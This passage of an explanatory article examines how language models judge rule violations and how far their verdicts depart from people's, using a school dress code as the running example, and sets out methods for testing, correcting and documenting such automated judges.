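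Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, though both affected people. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir prompted them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

These results seem to conflict with those of Nunes and colleagues, whose models took account of a rule's purpose, perhaps partly because a rule's purpose helps determine what the rule means, whereas sympathy for a defendant does not. The instructions also differed. Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, without telling the models to follow the law or to do justice, and Katz and Zamir's results suggest that such an instruction can largely determine which consideration counts. A school might therefore get very different verdicts from "Apply the dress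 code" and "Decide what would be fair". If it wants something in between, it would be safer to write the exceptions into the dress code than to rely on the model to balance the two.

### When departing from a rule is a mistake

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as students did, so anyone who thinks professionals are better judges than students should think them better than GPT-4o too.

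The argument based on students is weak because professionals may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness but worse at ignoring an irrelevant detail in an appeal.

What the judges were responding to also matters. A restaurant could state an exception for guide dogs in advance and apply it to every blind customer. A sympathetic portrait of a war crimes defendant is harder to defend as a reason for an exception, because two people who did the same thing could get different rulings if one made a better impression. Discretion can also hide prejudice, as it did at St George's.

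The choice-of-law result is harder to interpret. The experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, but in some versions the law was a flexible standard, which is meant to leave room for discretion. If the judges were mostly using that discretion, they should have departed from the law much less often when it was a fixed rule. They did depart from it less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

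Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, where some enthusiasts want them to interpret contracts and statutes. Posner objects in the lecture that a model can produce a plausible legal argument, but the reasons it gives may not be what led to its decision. Posner sees a similar gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they make them, so the objection applies to them too. A model's stated reason for rejecting an outfit still deserves some suspicion.

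Whether a judgment counts as an error depends on what the developer wants the system to reproduce. Suppose teachers would excuse a pupil whose skirt breaks the dress code because she has outgrown it and her family cannot yet afford another. A model that applies the code literally gets this case wrong if the target is the teachers' verdicts, but it is the teachers who are wrong if the target is the code as written.

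The school could check which departures its teachers make by showing them pairs of cases. In one pair, the second pupil has an excuse that the school would accept from anyone. In another, the second pupil is merely more popular. A teacher with sound judgment should give different verdicts in the first pair and the same verdict in the second. The school could use the same pairs to test a model.

### Harsher or more lenient

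Reading literally can make a model judge more harshly than people do, but the harshness may have other causes. In 2024, Jain, Calacci and Wilson asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude about videos from home security cameras. The models sometimes recommended calling the police even when they answered that no crime was taking place. Newer models have replaced all of those versions, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

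More recent models also expect too much punishment. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, how observers would and should react to everyday breaches of social norms, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. Human participants expected an observer to do nothing in 60% of their answers about strangers, 38% about acquaintances and colleagues, and 22% about family and close friends.

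The models predicted gossip and verbal confrontation too often and inaction too rarely, although the three proprietary models and one open model shifted towards inaction for strangers. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

The three open models rated the behaviour as more wrong than people did, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave ratings similar to people's, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated it as less wrong. A model can therefore judge an act about as people do and still expect more punishment for it than they do. This is a reason for the school to ask whether an outfit breaks the code rather than whether a teacher would send the pupil home.

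Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found that models were stricter than people when judging answers about cultural norms. Two models and three human annotators decided whether an answer matched a documented norm, such as waiting to open a present in Indonesia. Kappa between the models and the annotators was 0.72 and 0.73. When a model accepted an answer, annotators agreed 96% of the time, so most disagreements were about answers a model faulted. The check used only 105 human labels, too few to measure precisely how much stricter the models were.

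Models and people differed much more in how they labelled offensive language in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. Seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used to test screen layouts on people. The paper's regression results imply that the models labelled about 79% of the tweets as offensive on average, with every model above 70%. People had labelled between 52% and 59% as offensive, depending on the layout.

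On average, the models labelled tweets as hate speech about 33% of the time, close to people's 30%, but the rate was 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.6% for GPT-5.4. On the same tweets, GPT-5.4 was much more lenient than people about hate speech, though harsher about offensive language.

An example in the prompt may be one reason for the high rate of offensive labels. In it, a cheerful tweet about getting an apartment contained a swear word and was labelled as offensive language. A model that follows this example will tend to label any swearing as offensive, even if it is not aimed at anyone.

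Models can also be more lenient than people. In mock trials described in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models gave guilty verdicts 21% of the time and people 49%. Differences between models can be even larger. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract for a more profitable offer when the other side would be fully compensated. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

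The school cannot tell from such results whether a particular model will judge clothes more harshly than its teachers do. It should also expect the number of pupils accused to change if it switches models, even if the dress code stays the same.

### The same model with a different prompt

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* also shows how much models' answers depend on the way a developer sets up the task. The researchers asked models about offensive language and hate speech separately, or together in either order. They presented tweets one at a time or in batches of six, with or without a request for a confidence score. This produced 12 designs, all with the same definitions, and each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

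Repeating the same design gave nearly the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed but the model stayed the same, the median kappa fell to 0.76. If anything, this drop understates the effect of the design, because the researchers compared each design's most common answer from three runs, which removes some of the random variation. Agreement with the majority human label was lower still, at 0.54.

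Having models label tweets in batches of six reduced the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. For hate speech, batching raised the share in three models and lowered it in four, so a developer cannot correct for it with a single adjustment. Asking for a confidence score also raised the share labelled offensive, by 2.3 points.

Suppose a researcher uses these labels to estimate how common offensive language is on a platform. The usual margin of error covers only the luck of which tweets ended up in the sample. The table shows how the margin grows as the calculation takes in other sources of variation:

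| Variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which tweets are in the sample | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Plus repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Plus task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Plus choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

Collecting more tweets reduces only the sampling error. A researcher with a million tweets and a single prompt would get a very precise estimate of what one model produces under one design.

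People's labels also depend on the design, but less than the models' do. Across the six designs without confidence scores, the share of items the models labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much as people's did across five layouts. For hate speech, the models' share varied 1.9 times as much. These ratios are rough because the designs for people and models differed. Asking for both labels together lowered people's offensive share by 6.0 points but raised the models' by 2.7. A school that has tested a question on people therefore still has to test it on the model.

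Confidence scores are also a poor way to find doubtful labels. The models' stated confidence differed by an average of 5 to 10 points from how often they gave the same label in another run or under another design, but by 16 to 22 points from how often they agreed with an individual person. The scores also fell when the same tweets appeared in batches. If the school sends a teacher only the outfits with low confidence scores, it will miss many that the model judges consistently but differently from people.

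These designs all used the same wording. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) varied it, putting 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics to nine open models. In one illustration, a model answers "yes" both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" Kim and colleagues found that a model could do well on average and still almost never correctly answer every version of a question about the same case.

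That test is very strict. Each case in law, medicine and finance had more than 50 yes-or-no versions, and a model that answers 95% of them correctly would get all of 54 right only about 6% of the time if its errors were independent. Still, a prompt that says "This outfit breaks the code, correct?" invites agreement, a risk that can be avoided by offering a neutral choice between "violation" and "no violation".

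Irrelevant or false statements in a prompt can also change a model's judgments. Nunes and colleagues told models that they had only four seconds to answer, though this did not affect their computing time. Gemini 1.5 Pro then found a violation in 54% of cases like the guide dog, compared with 70% when it was told to reflect. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not change significantly.

Arif and colleagues added a false claim about a country's customs to questions with two possible answers, and the accuracy of three models fell from 76–87% to 29–44%. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may be less affected. If the school lets pupils add an explanation to a photograph, it should test what happens when a pupil writes that the head teacher has allowed ripped jeans.

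### Asking what is likely and what should happen

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* is closest in terminology to the dress-code experiment, because it compares "descriptive" and "normative" questions. It presents 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race or gender. In a hiring case, the descriptive question asks which person is likely to get an interview, and the normative question asks which one should.

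The researchers measured how much more often each model treated the two people equally when asked what should happen than when asked what was likely. A model would score 1 if it always treated them equally when asked what should happen and never did when asked what was likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, and close to zero when the prompt no longer told it to choose one person. In a simplified version of the prompt, removing a single word shifted some models' scores by as much as 0.46.

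"Descriptive" here means predicting an outcome. For example, a model can correctly answer that an employer will probably prefer one applicant, because employers have discriminated in the past. In the dress-code experiment, however, a descriptive answer reports a feature already in the picture, such as a short skirt. The scores therefore don't show whether a model would find more violations when asked about features than when asked for a verdict. The school could find out by asking the same model both kinds of question about the same outfits, in separate conversations so that one answer cannot affect the other.

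The study found that all six models, when forced to choose between equally qualified people, favoured whoever came first in the prompt. This effect matters for any comparison between two items, so a school that asks a model which of two outfits is less suitable should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treat a changed answer as a tie.

### Splitting a code into a checklist

A developer can ask a model a list of narrow questions and have a program combine the answers, instead of asking the model for one verdict. This makes each decision easier to trace, but the questions may not cover the whole policy.

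Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used this approach to test whether chatbots comply with written policies. They had software extract 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including financial regulations and the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models. An expert compared 56 extracted rules with the original passages and judged 53 faithful. But some of the rules that passed had lost a qualification. One prohibition was missing its exception for cases in which obeying it would make a more serious harm possible, so a chatbot that correctly relied on the exception would count as breaking the rule. Rhodes and Singer conclude that their method overstates violations, but they do not estimate by how much.

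Suppose the dress code bans text and images "except the school crest", but the checklist asks only "Is there any text or image?" If 30 of 100 outfits have text or an image, and 12 of those have only the crest, the checklist gives 30 violations instead of 18, because it wrongly includes the 12 pupils whose outfits have only the crest.

This mistake is easy to spot, but exceptions that apply to the whole code are easier to lose because they belong to no single clause. For example, a program that turns clauses into questions may leave out a closing sentence that lets the head teacher relax the rules in hot weather. Splitting the code into questions can also make a system too lenient, for instance if it drops a catch-all ban on "anything similar".

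Even if a long checklist is no worse in other ways, it accumulates more mistakes than the three dress-code questions did. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to 4% of questions and the errors are independent, twelve questions would flag 39% of acceptable outfits as violations, compared with 11.5% for three. Dividing each clause into finer questions can therefore make the system harsher even if the dress code stays the same.

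In Rhodes and Singer's results, the violation rate depends heavily on how violations are counted. They tested each rule with four prompts, ranging from a plain request to one that pressed the chatbot to break the rule. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's strictest rules in 36% of the individual tests, but it violated 71% of those rules at least once. A reader who sees only the second figure could easily think that GPT-4o breaks these rules most of the time.

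The choice of judge also affected how many violations were found. Rhodes and Singer had a Claude model judge the chatbots' responses, then gave some of the same responses to a Google model and an OpenAI model. On 40 of GPT-4o's responses, the Google model found violations in 22.5%, the Claude model in 35% and the OpenAI model in 42.5%. The ranking of the chatbots from most to least compliant hardly changed. A company choosing between chatbots could therefore rely on any of the three judges, but a school deciding whether to punish a pupil for an outfit needs a judge that is suitably strict, not just one that can rank outfits.

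In exam grading, a single overall judgment can also produce a good ranking. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that when Posner had ChatGPT grade a contracts exam with little guidance, its grades correlated very highly with Posner's own. This may be enough if grades depend only on rank, but if students need a certain mark to pass, a model with a high correlation could still fail twice as many of them.

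To choose between a checklist and an overall verdict, the school could run three prompts on the same outfits and compare each with its teachers' verdicts:

| Prompt | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | The whole code | "Violation" or "no violation", then the clause |
| Full checklist | One question per clause, with every exception included | A yes or no for each clause |
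| Bare checklist | The same questions without the exceptions | A yes or no for each clause |

The difference between the two checklists shows how many violations come from lost exceptions. The difference between the full checklist and the overall verdict shows the combined effect of accumulated mistakes and of asking about an outfit's features instead of whether it is a violation. If the overall verdict matches the teachers' judgments best, the school can still use the full checklist to explain decisions, and have a teacher look at any outfit for which the checklist and the verdict give different answers.

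## Testing a system against human judgment and correcting it

Once the school has software that gives verdicts on outfits, it needs to know how often those verdicts differ from its teachers', in which direction, and for which pupils. It can find out in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the outfits that the software will judge in practice.
2. Have the people whose judgment it should reproduce give verdicts on them under the written code, without seeing the software's answers.
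3. Measure how far those people agree with each other.
4. Compare the software's verdicts with theirs, counting errors in each direction separately.

The sample has to include outfits that the software passed, because a school that reviews only flagged outfits can find false positives but not false negatives. If violations are rare, the school may want to review every flagged outfit and one in ten of the rest, but it must then count each unflagged outfit in the sample as ten. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample can mislead, because a model may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others.

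Small error rates also matter more when violations are rare. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks a platform's rules. A model that catches 90% of those posts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless posts will flag 0.19% of all posts, nearly twice the true violation rate, and about half of the flagged posts will be harmless.

The third step provides a standard for judging the software's score. If a typical teacher agrees with the majority of colleagues on 88% of outfits, software that agrees with the majority on 87% does about as well as another teacher would. The same 87% would be poor if a typical teacher agreed with the majority on 99%.

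Test results apply only to the version of the system tested. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the share of the same 3,000 tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across 84 combinations of model and task design. A school that changes the model or the prompt should repeat the test.

### Why factual test labels can hide the error

Suppose teachers find violations in 200 of 1,000 outfits, while factual answers about the same outfits imply 280, consisting of those 200 and 80 more. Two imaginary programs each reproduce one set of labels perfectly:

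| | Tested on factual labels | Tested on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Program that reproduces factual labels | 100% correct | 92% correct, with 80 false positives |
| Program that reproduces verdicts | 92% correct, with 80 apparent false negatives | 100% correct |

A developer who tests on factual labels will choose the first program and think the second too lenient. Testing on held-back data does not help, because its labels are too harsh in the same way as the training labels.

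Balagopalan and colleagues say that the simplest step for anyone using a ready-made model is to test it on verdicts collected for the setting where they will use it. The school can do this even if the vendor will not disclose how it trained the model.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose the school tests two systems on 1,000 outfits, of which its teachers judged 200 to be violations:

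| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 80 | 50 |
| False negatives | 20 | 50 |
| Outfits flagged | 260 | 200 |
| Agreement with teachers | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Acceptable outfits wrongly flagged | 10% | 6.25% |
| Violations caught | 90% | 75% |

System A has the higher kappa, although it wrongly flags 30 more pupils. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is lower for A. Teachers find violations in 20% of outfits and A flags 26%, so they would agree by chance on 0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.74, or 64.4% of outfits. For B, which flags 20%, chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80, or 68%. Both systems agree with teachers on 90% of outfits, so A's agreement exceeds chance by more.

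A third system with A's errors reversed, 20 false positives and 80 false negatives, would also agree with teachers 90% of the time, but its kappa would be only 0.65. When violations are in the minority and raw agreement is equal, kappa is higher for the harsher system. A developer who picks the system with the highest kappa may therefore unknowingly choose one that makes more false accusations.

The school should report false positives and false negatives separately and decide how much each matters. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, B is better, because its weighted error total is 200 (50 × 3 + 50) and A's is 260 (80 × 3 + 20). If a missed violation is three times as bad as a false accusation, A is better, with a total of 140 to B's 200.

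A small test makes it hard to tell whether a system is more prone to false positives or false negatives. In a test of 100 outfits, a system might make eight false positives and two false negatives. If both kinds of error were equally likely, ten errors would still split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 11% of the time. If a larger test produced 80 false positives and 20 false negatives, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

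### Contested outfits, pupils and the spread of opinion

Counting 80 false positives assumes that every outfit has one right answer. If 9 of 20 teachers would have rejected an outfit, flagging it is a much smaller error than flagging one that nobody objected to. The school can report errors separately for contested and uncontested outfits. If most of A's false positives are contested, sending close calls to a teacher would prevent many of them. If most are outfits that every teacher accepted, the software is probably applying a clause incorrectly.

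Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups of pupils. Suppose girls wore half of the 800 acceptable outfits in the test and boys wore the other half. If 60 of A's false positives are girls and 20 are boys, A wrongly flags 15% of the girls' acceptable outfits and 5% of the boys', even though its overall rate is 10%. Small groups need extra cases because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the software wrongly flags 4 of 40 pupils in religious dress, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

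If the software gives scores, the school can compare each score with the share of teachers who found a violation. The average difference shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall. The mean absolute difference also includes errors that cancel out in that average.

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) describes two further measures for models that predict each annotator's answer. One scores the model separately for each annotator and averages the scores, so that a few prolific annotators do not dominate the result. The other checks whether the model predicts disagreement on the items where people disagree.

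Even a score that exactly matches the spread of opinion does not settle what to do. If 60% of teachers find that an outfit breaks the rules and the software scores it 0.6, the school must still decide whether to punish the pupil. Four in ten teachers will disagree with a punishment, and six in ten will disagree with letting the outfit pass.

### Opinions and slips

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to measure how many people would disagree with a system's decisions. Comparing each decision with every label would count careless clicks as disagreement, so they tried to estimate each person's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering earlier answers.

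The method relies on people who judged the same item twice. Let *p* be the chance that an answer differs from the person's primary label. With two possible answers, a person contradicts themselves when exactly one of the two answers is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

r = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In Jigsaw's public dataset of comments labelled for toxicity, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on one group of closely contested comments. The formula gives a slip rate of about 17.6%. Suppose 60% of annotators call one of these comments toxic. If *q* is the share whose primary label is "toxic", then 0.60 = *q* × 0.824 + (1 − *q*) × 0.176, which makes *q* about 65%. Removing the slips makes the majority slightly larger, but about 35% of people would still disagree with the more popular decision.

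The team then drew ten answers per comment from the adjusted shares and compared the system's decision with each one. A toxicity model's ranking score (0.5 for random guessing) fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against these sampled answers.

Gordon and colleagues tested how much of this fall was unavoidable by scoring an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority answer. It scored 0.734 on toxicity, so the real model was already close to it. The oracle matched 62.6% of the adjusted answers when judging whether articles were credible, compared with 91.1% for recognising objects in pictures and 99.7% for choosing the meaning of a word. These percentages are upper limits for any system that gives one answer per item, but a system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score above 0.734.

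A check on the method suggests that it removes only part of the noise. On 577 comments that at least one person had judged three or more times, the adjustment brought measured accuracy 27.4% closer to the accuracy based on people's most common answers. The method also assumes that a person who gives inconsistent answers has one real opinion, but some people might accept either decision.

A school could use this approach before it buys any software. It could show some teachers the same outfits twice, a few weeks apart, and estimate how many teachers would accept even the most popular verdicts. If 70% would, a clearer dress code would probably help more than a better model.

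### Whether a model can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also compare a model with individual people, but their method ends in a pass or a fail. It tests whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items, chosen at random. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
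2. Set one person aside, say teacher A. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model and the share who agree with A.
3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as A's, and give A a point if A's is at least as high as the model's. Both get a point in a tie.
4. Divide each total by the number of items. The results are called advantage probabilities.
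5. Use a statistical test to check whether the model's figure is higher than A's minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
6. Repeat this for every other person, and correct the results for the number of tests, since each extra test is another chance of a false win.
7. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most.

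Suppose teacher A and the model agree on 80 of 100 outfits. On the other 20, the two remaining teachers both side with the model 8 times, both side with A 6 times, and split 6 times. Agreements and splits are ties, which count for both the model and A, so the model scores (80 + 6 + 8)/100 = 0.94 and A scores (80 + 6 + 6)/100 = 0.92. With no allowance, the model's lead of two outfits could easily be luck, but with an allowance ε of 0.1 or 0.2, the model clearly wins against A.

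Performance in the original experiments depended heavily on the task. At least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. On pictures of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. A model might likewise judge printed text well and skin exposure badly, so the school should test each clause of its code separately.

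A model can pass the test and still be harsher than the teachers it is compared with. Suppose three teachers agree on every outfit and find 20 violations in 100 outfits, while the model flags those 20 and 10 more. It ties with each teacher on 90 outfits and loses on 10. With the allowance for experts, it passes, although it flags 50% more violations than any teacher.

A model that never finds a violation can also pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that when one answer is very common, a model that always gives it benefits from many ties. If all three teachers find the same 5 violations in 100 outfits, a model that approves every outfit ties on 95 and passes even with an ε of 0.1.

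Their remedy is to weight each item by how rare its majority label is. The 5 violations then count as much in total as the 95 acceptable outfits, and the model fails the test. But the weighted sample carries about as much information as 19 equally weighted outfits, so the school would need to collect more violations to get a reliable result.

A developer can also make the test easier by choosing careless annotators, since a model can represent a careless group better than its members do. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting how well the annotators agreed with each other.

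The original test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how agreement changes. By default, the model passes if there is strong evidence that it increases disagreement by no more than 10%.

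This version handles rare violations better. In the example with 5 violations, replacing one teacher with a model that approves everything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48, and the model would fail. This version still does not show the direction of the errors.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, and none passed on a collection that measures hate speech. The pass rate rose to 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets with at least one prompt.

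They advise against using the test when alpha among the people is below 0.2. In simulations, a model that answered at random passed only when human agreement fell below 0.1. A model that followed the larger of two groups with different opinions also passed often. If pupils and teachers read the dress code differently, the school should run the test within each group, with at least three labels per outfit from each group.

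### Moving the threshold

If the software flags too many outfits, the easiest correction is to raise its verdict threshold. System A flags 260 outfits, so the school might raise the threshold until the system flags 200, or until false positives fall to an acceptable number. To do this, the school needs the system's scores and a set of teachers' verdicts. It should choose the threshold on one set of outfits and test it on another, because a threshold that suits one sample partly reflects that sample's quirks.

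A single threshold works well if the software's scores are all too high by a similar amount. It fails if the error varies by item. Suppose a model trained on factual labels scores two outfits as follows:

| | Model's score | Share of teachers who find a violation | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortish skirt | 0.70 | 60% | Violation |
| Shirt with a tiny logo | 0.80 | 20% | No violation |

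Nearly everyone sees the logo, but few teachers would punish a pupil for it. The software flags both outfits at a threshold of 0.65, only the shirt at 0.75, and neither at 0.85. At 0.75, both verdicts are wrong. No threshold makes both correct, because the shirt scores higher than the outfit that should be flagged, and moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

In the dress-code experiment, the gap between factual labels and verdicts was much larger for meals and pets than for clothing and comments, so a threshold that suits one rule may not suit another. Balagopalan and colleagues also compared items with the same factual label within each setting, and found that the verdicts on those items often fell outside the range expected by chance. A uniform shift could explain some of this, and the team did not test whether a new threshold would correct its models.

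The school could set a separate threshold for each clause. This would help with the logo if the model scores text and skirts separately, but not when teachers treat two violations of the same clause differently, such as a shirt with a brand name and one with a charity's name.

### Retraining on a small set of verdicts

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new examples. Unlike changing the threshold, it can change how the model ranks cases. The school could start with a model trained on plentiful factual labels and fine-tune it on a few hundred verdicts from teachers, so that it learns to rank the skirt above the logo.

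Balagopalan and colleagues proposed this as a possible remedy but did not test it. Their results are somewhat encouraging, because using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as losing at least half of the normative training data. A few hundred verdicts might therefore be as useful as a much larger number of factual labels. It is unclear whether combining the two works better than using the verdicts alone, so the school should compare both.

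Fine-tuning can teach the model only about the kinds of outfit in the new set. If no teacher judged charity shirts, the model may keep rejecting them. If only a few teachers label the outfits, it may also learn one strict teacher's habits. The school needs a separate set of verdicts for the final test, and must collect new verdicts if the dress code changes.

A school that uses a language model through an outside service may be able to put a few judged outfits in the prompt instead. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Calderon and colleagues found that four examples improved nearly all their models. In the newer and larger comparison by Omar and colleagues, models passed 35.3% of the time with examples and 37.3% without. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so the school can only find out whether examples help by trying them.

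### Correcting an estimated rate

Sometimes the school only wants to know how common violations are, perhaps to see whether a new dress code is working. The share of outfits that the software flags is a biased estimate of this, but the school can correct it with two figures from a human-labelled sample: sensitivity, the share of real violations that the software flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable outfits that it passes.

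If the true violation rate is θ, the software flags a share

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

System A's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. If it flags 18% of outfits next term, the estimated true violation rate is (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 10%. Half of the pupils it flags would probably have done nothing wrong, compared with 31% in the original test, because there would be fewer real violations.

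*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula on a larger scale. GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. If it called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be (0.10 − 0.032) / 0.840, or about 8%. The calculation assumes error rates are the same for all kinds of pairs, but none of the 164 pairs came from two human-written reviews.

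Reusing error rates measured on one group for another can be risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to mark two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A perfect judge would score 1 and a useless one 0. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A school that borrows another school's error rates could likewise conclude that its pupils break the dress code more often than the other school's pupils when they break it less.

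The formula divides by the same quantity, so when a judge is poor, small mistakes in the error rates cause large errors in its result. It also cannot recover violations from a judge that finds none, because a reported rate of zero gives zero or a negative number. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model reported no defects in a set of conversations with software agents, and people then confirmed 23.

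Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to assume that error rates carry over. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small human-labelled sample with a model's predictions for a much larger one. The resulting margins of error are valid however bad the model is, and they get narrower as it improves. In its simplest form, the estimate is

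rate in the human sample + (model's rate in the large sample − model's rate in the human sample)

Suppose teachers judge a random 500 outfits and find violations in 19%. The software flags 24% of the same outfits and 26% of another 10,000. The estimated violation rate is 19% + (26% − 24%), or 21%. The software's tendency to flag too many outfits cancels out because it raises both of its rates. The two-point difference between those rates suggests that the teachers' sample happened to contain slightly too few violations.

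If the software and the teachers disagree on 10% of outfits, the margin of error is about 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the teachers' sample alone. To get the same precision without the software, the school would need about 720 teacher-judged outfits instead of 500. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the part in brackets by a number chosen to reduce the uncertainty. Here the best number is about 0.62, which reduces the margin to 2.5 points.

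The outfits that people label must be a random sample of the outfits the school wants to describe. If teachers judge only summer clothes, the method will not give a sound estimate for the whole year. Fiedler found that PPI++ performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the automated judge was poor, but PPI++ generally needs new human labels for each model being compared. If annotators gave factual answers instead of verdicts, either method would estimate the factual rate, and the margin of error would not reflect the problem.

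Neither method changes any individual decision. The school may learn that 21% of outfits break the code while the software flags 26%, but it still does not know which pupils the software has wrongly flagged.

### Documenting the labels

Anyone who reuses a dataset or model needs to know what question the labellers were asked. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose the labelling prompts, whether a model was trained on factual labels, and what kind of labels they used to test it. They also want developers to warn that a model trained on factual labels may do worse at judging violations.

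They suggest two existing formats. A datasheet describes how someone assembled a dataset and what it is for, and a model card describes a trained model's purpose and test results. For the dress-code software, the entries about labels might include:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Does this outfit break the dress code?", with the whole code on screen |
| Annotators | 20 teachers at one school, with their agreement before any discussion |
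| What they knew | A first violation means a note home; they saw no suggestions from the software |
| Combining votes | A majority decides; the dataset also contains every individual vote |
| Test | 1,000 outfits from ordinary school days, with 80 false positives and 20 false negatives |
| Unsuitable uses | Other dress codes, or any punishment without a teacher's review |

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to manage how they prepare training, validation and test data, including annotation and labelling. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A provider that uses factual labels in place of verdicts is making such an assumption, though the article does not require it to collect verdicts instead.

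Under the Act as adopted, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so providers should check the amended law for the date that applies to them. The high-risk list includes software that monitors exams for cheating, selects job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. It does not mention dress codes, so a school buying dress-code software would have to ask the vendor for the labelling questions and test results, preferably before signing the contract.
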